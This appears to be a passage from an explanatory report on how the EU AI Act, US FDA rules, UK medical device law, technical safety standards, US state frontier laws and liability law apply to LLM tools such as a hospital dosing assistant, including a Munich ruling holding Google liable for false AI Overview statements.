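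For a medical device, the evidence is mainly technical documentation, a risk assessment and test results, which an independent body reviews. The EU AI Act was only partly written with LLMs in mind. The Commission proposed it in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the Parliament and the member states' governments added the chapter on general-purpose models during negotiations.

### When the model comes from another company

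Most companies and hospitals that build a dosing assistant will use someone else's model. The Act places the high-risk duties on the *provider*, normally the organisation that develops the finished system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name.

Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, anyone who changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. A hospital that turned an ordinary chatbot into a dosing assistant could therefore become a provider without intending to, and be responsible for showing that the chatbot's training data were suitable, although the hospital has never seen them. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from a Brussels research centre, notes that the risk category of general-purpose systems is particularly hard to determine because their intended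 purpose is less clear.

The 2026 changes require the original provider to give the new provider more help by supplying adequate technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and ways the system fails, and giving access for testing. The original provider has no such obligation if it clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A hospital that ignored such a statement would still have to meet all the new provider's duties, but would have no right to the information it needs to do so.

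If a software company buys access to a model and builds a medical product around it, the Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on what information and technical access the model's developer will provide. The Act leaves the details to them, and a small company may have little power to get training data or early notice of changes from a large developer.

Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to give information to companies that build on their models and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that developers whose models pose *systemic risks*, meaning risks with a significant effect across the EU market, must also evaluate the models, protect them against cyberattacks and report incidents. Meeting these duties does not establish that a model gives correct doses. A voluntary code of practice explains how to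 comply, but following it does not create the legal presumption of compliance that following a harmonised standard would.

### Medical devices in the United States

In the United States, software can be a medical device if its maker intends people to use it for diagnosis or treatment. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates such devices, but the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that supports clinical decisions. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

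- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as an X-ray or a heart trace.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records or guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to health professionals, not to patients.
- It lets those professionals review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

A dosing assistant that shows nurses the relevant page of the drug list might meet all four criteria. One that gives only a number would probably fail the fourth, and one that advises patients would fail the third. The FDA's non-binding guidance, revised in January 2026, also indicates that the agency would not enforce device rules against some software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate.

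The fourth condition is based on the assumption that professionals who can check the reasons will notice mistakes, but the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study usually gave up a right answer when a citation seemed to support a wrong one. A feature that exempts a product from FDA control may therefore give less protection than the exemption relies on.

Other LLM tools are not regulated as medical devices because of how their makers describe them. Software that only handles administrative work is generally not a device. A general chatbot usually isn't one either if its developer doesn't promote it for diagnosis or treatment, even if many people use it for those purposes.

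For tools that do count as devices, the law sets no general limit on errors. Most makers show that a new device is as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale, while makers of the riskiest devices usually need clinical trials. The FDA can also approve planned changes in advance, along with the maker's plan for testing them. This suits software that changes often, but a company that depends on another developer's model may not know how the next version will differ.

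### Medical devices in the United Kingdom

British law also treats software with a medical purpose as a medical device, under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. According to NHS England's 2025 guidance on tools that record consultations, software that only transcribes speech is unlikely to be a medical device, but software that uses generative AI to summarise the consultation probably is. The maker of a tool in the lowest risk class declares that it complies, without independent assessment.

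England also has two mandatory standards that require something closely resembling a safety case. DCB0129 applies to makers of health software and DCB0160 to the organisations that use it, and each requires a hazard log and a clinical safety case report. They can apply even to software that isn't a medical device. Neither sets an error rate, and both predate the widespread use of LLMs, but they require the hospital to judge the risk in its own setting instead of relying on the vendor's tests.

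### Aviation, road vehicles and general safety standards

The AI Act applies only indirectly to aircraft and cars. Most of its high-risk duties apply to them when the EU writes or updates the rules for those industries, and the 2026 changes require new aviation rules to take the Act's requirements into account. Machinery is now treated similarly, with matching requirements due by August 2028.

| Document | Status | Limit on errors | Main evidence | Written for LLMs? |
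|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's proposal on AI trustworthiness (2025) | Proposal | None for the model | Records of the data, training and tests | No |
| ISO/PAS 8800 on AI in road vehicles (2024) | Voluntary | None; the developer derives one | A safety argument backed by tests | No |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 on AI in functional safety (2024) | Guidance only | None | Depends on the type of AI and its role | No |
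| ISO/IEC 5259 on data quality (from 2024) | Voluntary | None; the user sets targets | Measurements and records of data quality | No |

EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, based its proposal on its earlier guidance for machine-learning systems that assist people or work alongside them. That guidance mainly covered models that are trained for a defined task and don't change once in use. Aviation's target of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours applies to the aircraft's systems, not to a model's answers, so a manufacturer could use a less reliable model if it added other safeguards.

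Under ISO/PAS 8800, carmakers similarly derive the requirements for an AI component from the safety requirements for the whole vehicle. For a voice assistant that controls steering, the developer would have to decide how quickly it must respond and how often it may misunderstand the driver. The standard provides a process for setting these limits but does not specify their values.

*Functional safety* concerns equipment that has to work correctly to prevent harm, such as a system that shuts down an overheating reactor. The main general standard, IEC 61508, sets numerical limits on how often such equipment may fail. A protective function that operates only occasionally may fail on fewer than 1 in 10 demands at the lowest of the standard's four levels, and on fewer than 1 in 10,000 at the highest. These limits apply to the complete function. For software, the standard mostly prescribes how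 engineers should develop and check it.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 explains why those methods don't transfer easily to AI. It divides AI technology into three classes. Engineers can assess the first with existing safety standards and the second with additional methods, but no known set of methods is sufficient for the third. A large language model that chose doses by itself would probably belong in the third. The hospital would then have good reason to assign the safety function to the software that blocks excessive doses, because engineers can assess that software with existing standards. ISO and IEC have been developing a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to turn the report's guidance into requirements.

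ISO/IEC 5259 defines ways to measure properties of data, such as how accurate, complete and up to date it is. A hospital could use it to report that pharmacists had reviewed 98% of its drug sheets in the past year, but would have to decide for itself whether 98% was enough. Developers can also apply the standard to samples of their training data.

### State laws on frontier developers

Several American states regulate the developers of the most capable models directly. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect in January 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) reports that Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

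These laws mainly concern catastrophes. California's, for example, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in a single incident, or cause over $1 billion in damage. An audit under such a law could show whether a developer follows its own safety framework, but a hospital would learn little from it about the risk of wrong doses.

### Who is liable for a false answer?

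In May 2026, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, held Google directly liable for false statements in its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results. When someone searched for a publisher's name together with the German word for "scam", the summary associated the publisher with dubious companies and accused it of trapping customers in subscriptions. None of the linked pages connected the publisher to those companies, and the first source listed did not mention the publisher.

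German courts usually hold search engines responsible for other people's pages only after someone reports an obvious violation. The Munich court instead treated the summary as Google's own statement, because the AI had evaluated and combined the sources to produce claims that none of them contained. The court reasoned that Google could have compared the summary with its sources but did not, even after the publisher complained.

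Google argued that users know they must check AI-generated information and can follow the links. The court replied that a statement's author is still liable even if readers could find the error by researching further. It added that the summary would be much less useful if people had to check every link. A vendor that told nurses to verify every dose might face the same objection.

The ruling is a limited precedent for safety-critical use. It concerned a company's reputation. The court ordered Google to stop making the statements, but did not decide on compensation or on whether Google has to check a summary before anyone complains. The order is an interim injunction (Vetrugno, 2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*), and Google reportedly intends to appeal (Xpert.Digital, 2026).

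A new EU directive on product liability matters more for injuries. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly includes software. An injured patient has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. If the maker refuses a court order to disclose relevant evidence, the court can presume that the product was defective. A vendor that kept no record of which model version gave a dose, or how that version was tested, could find it harder to defend against the claim.
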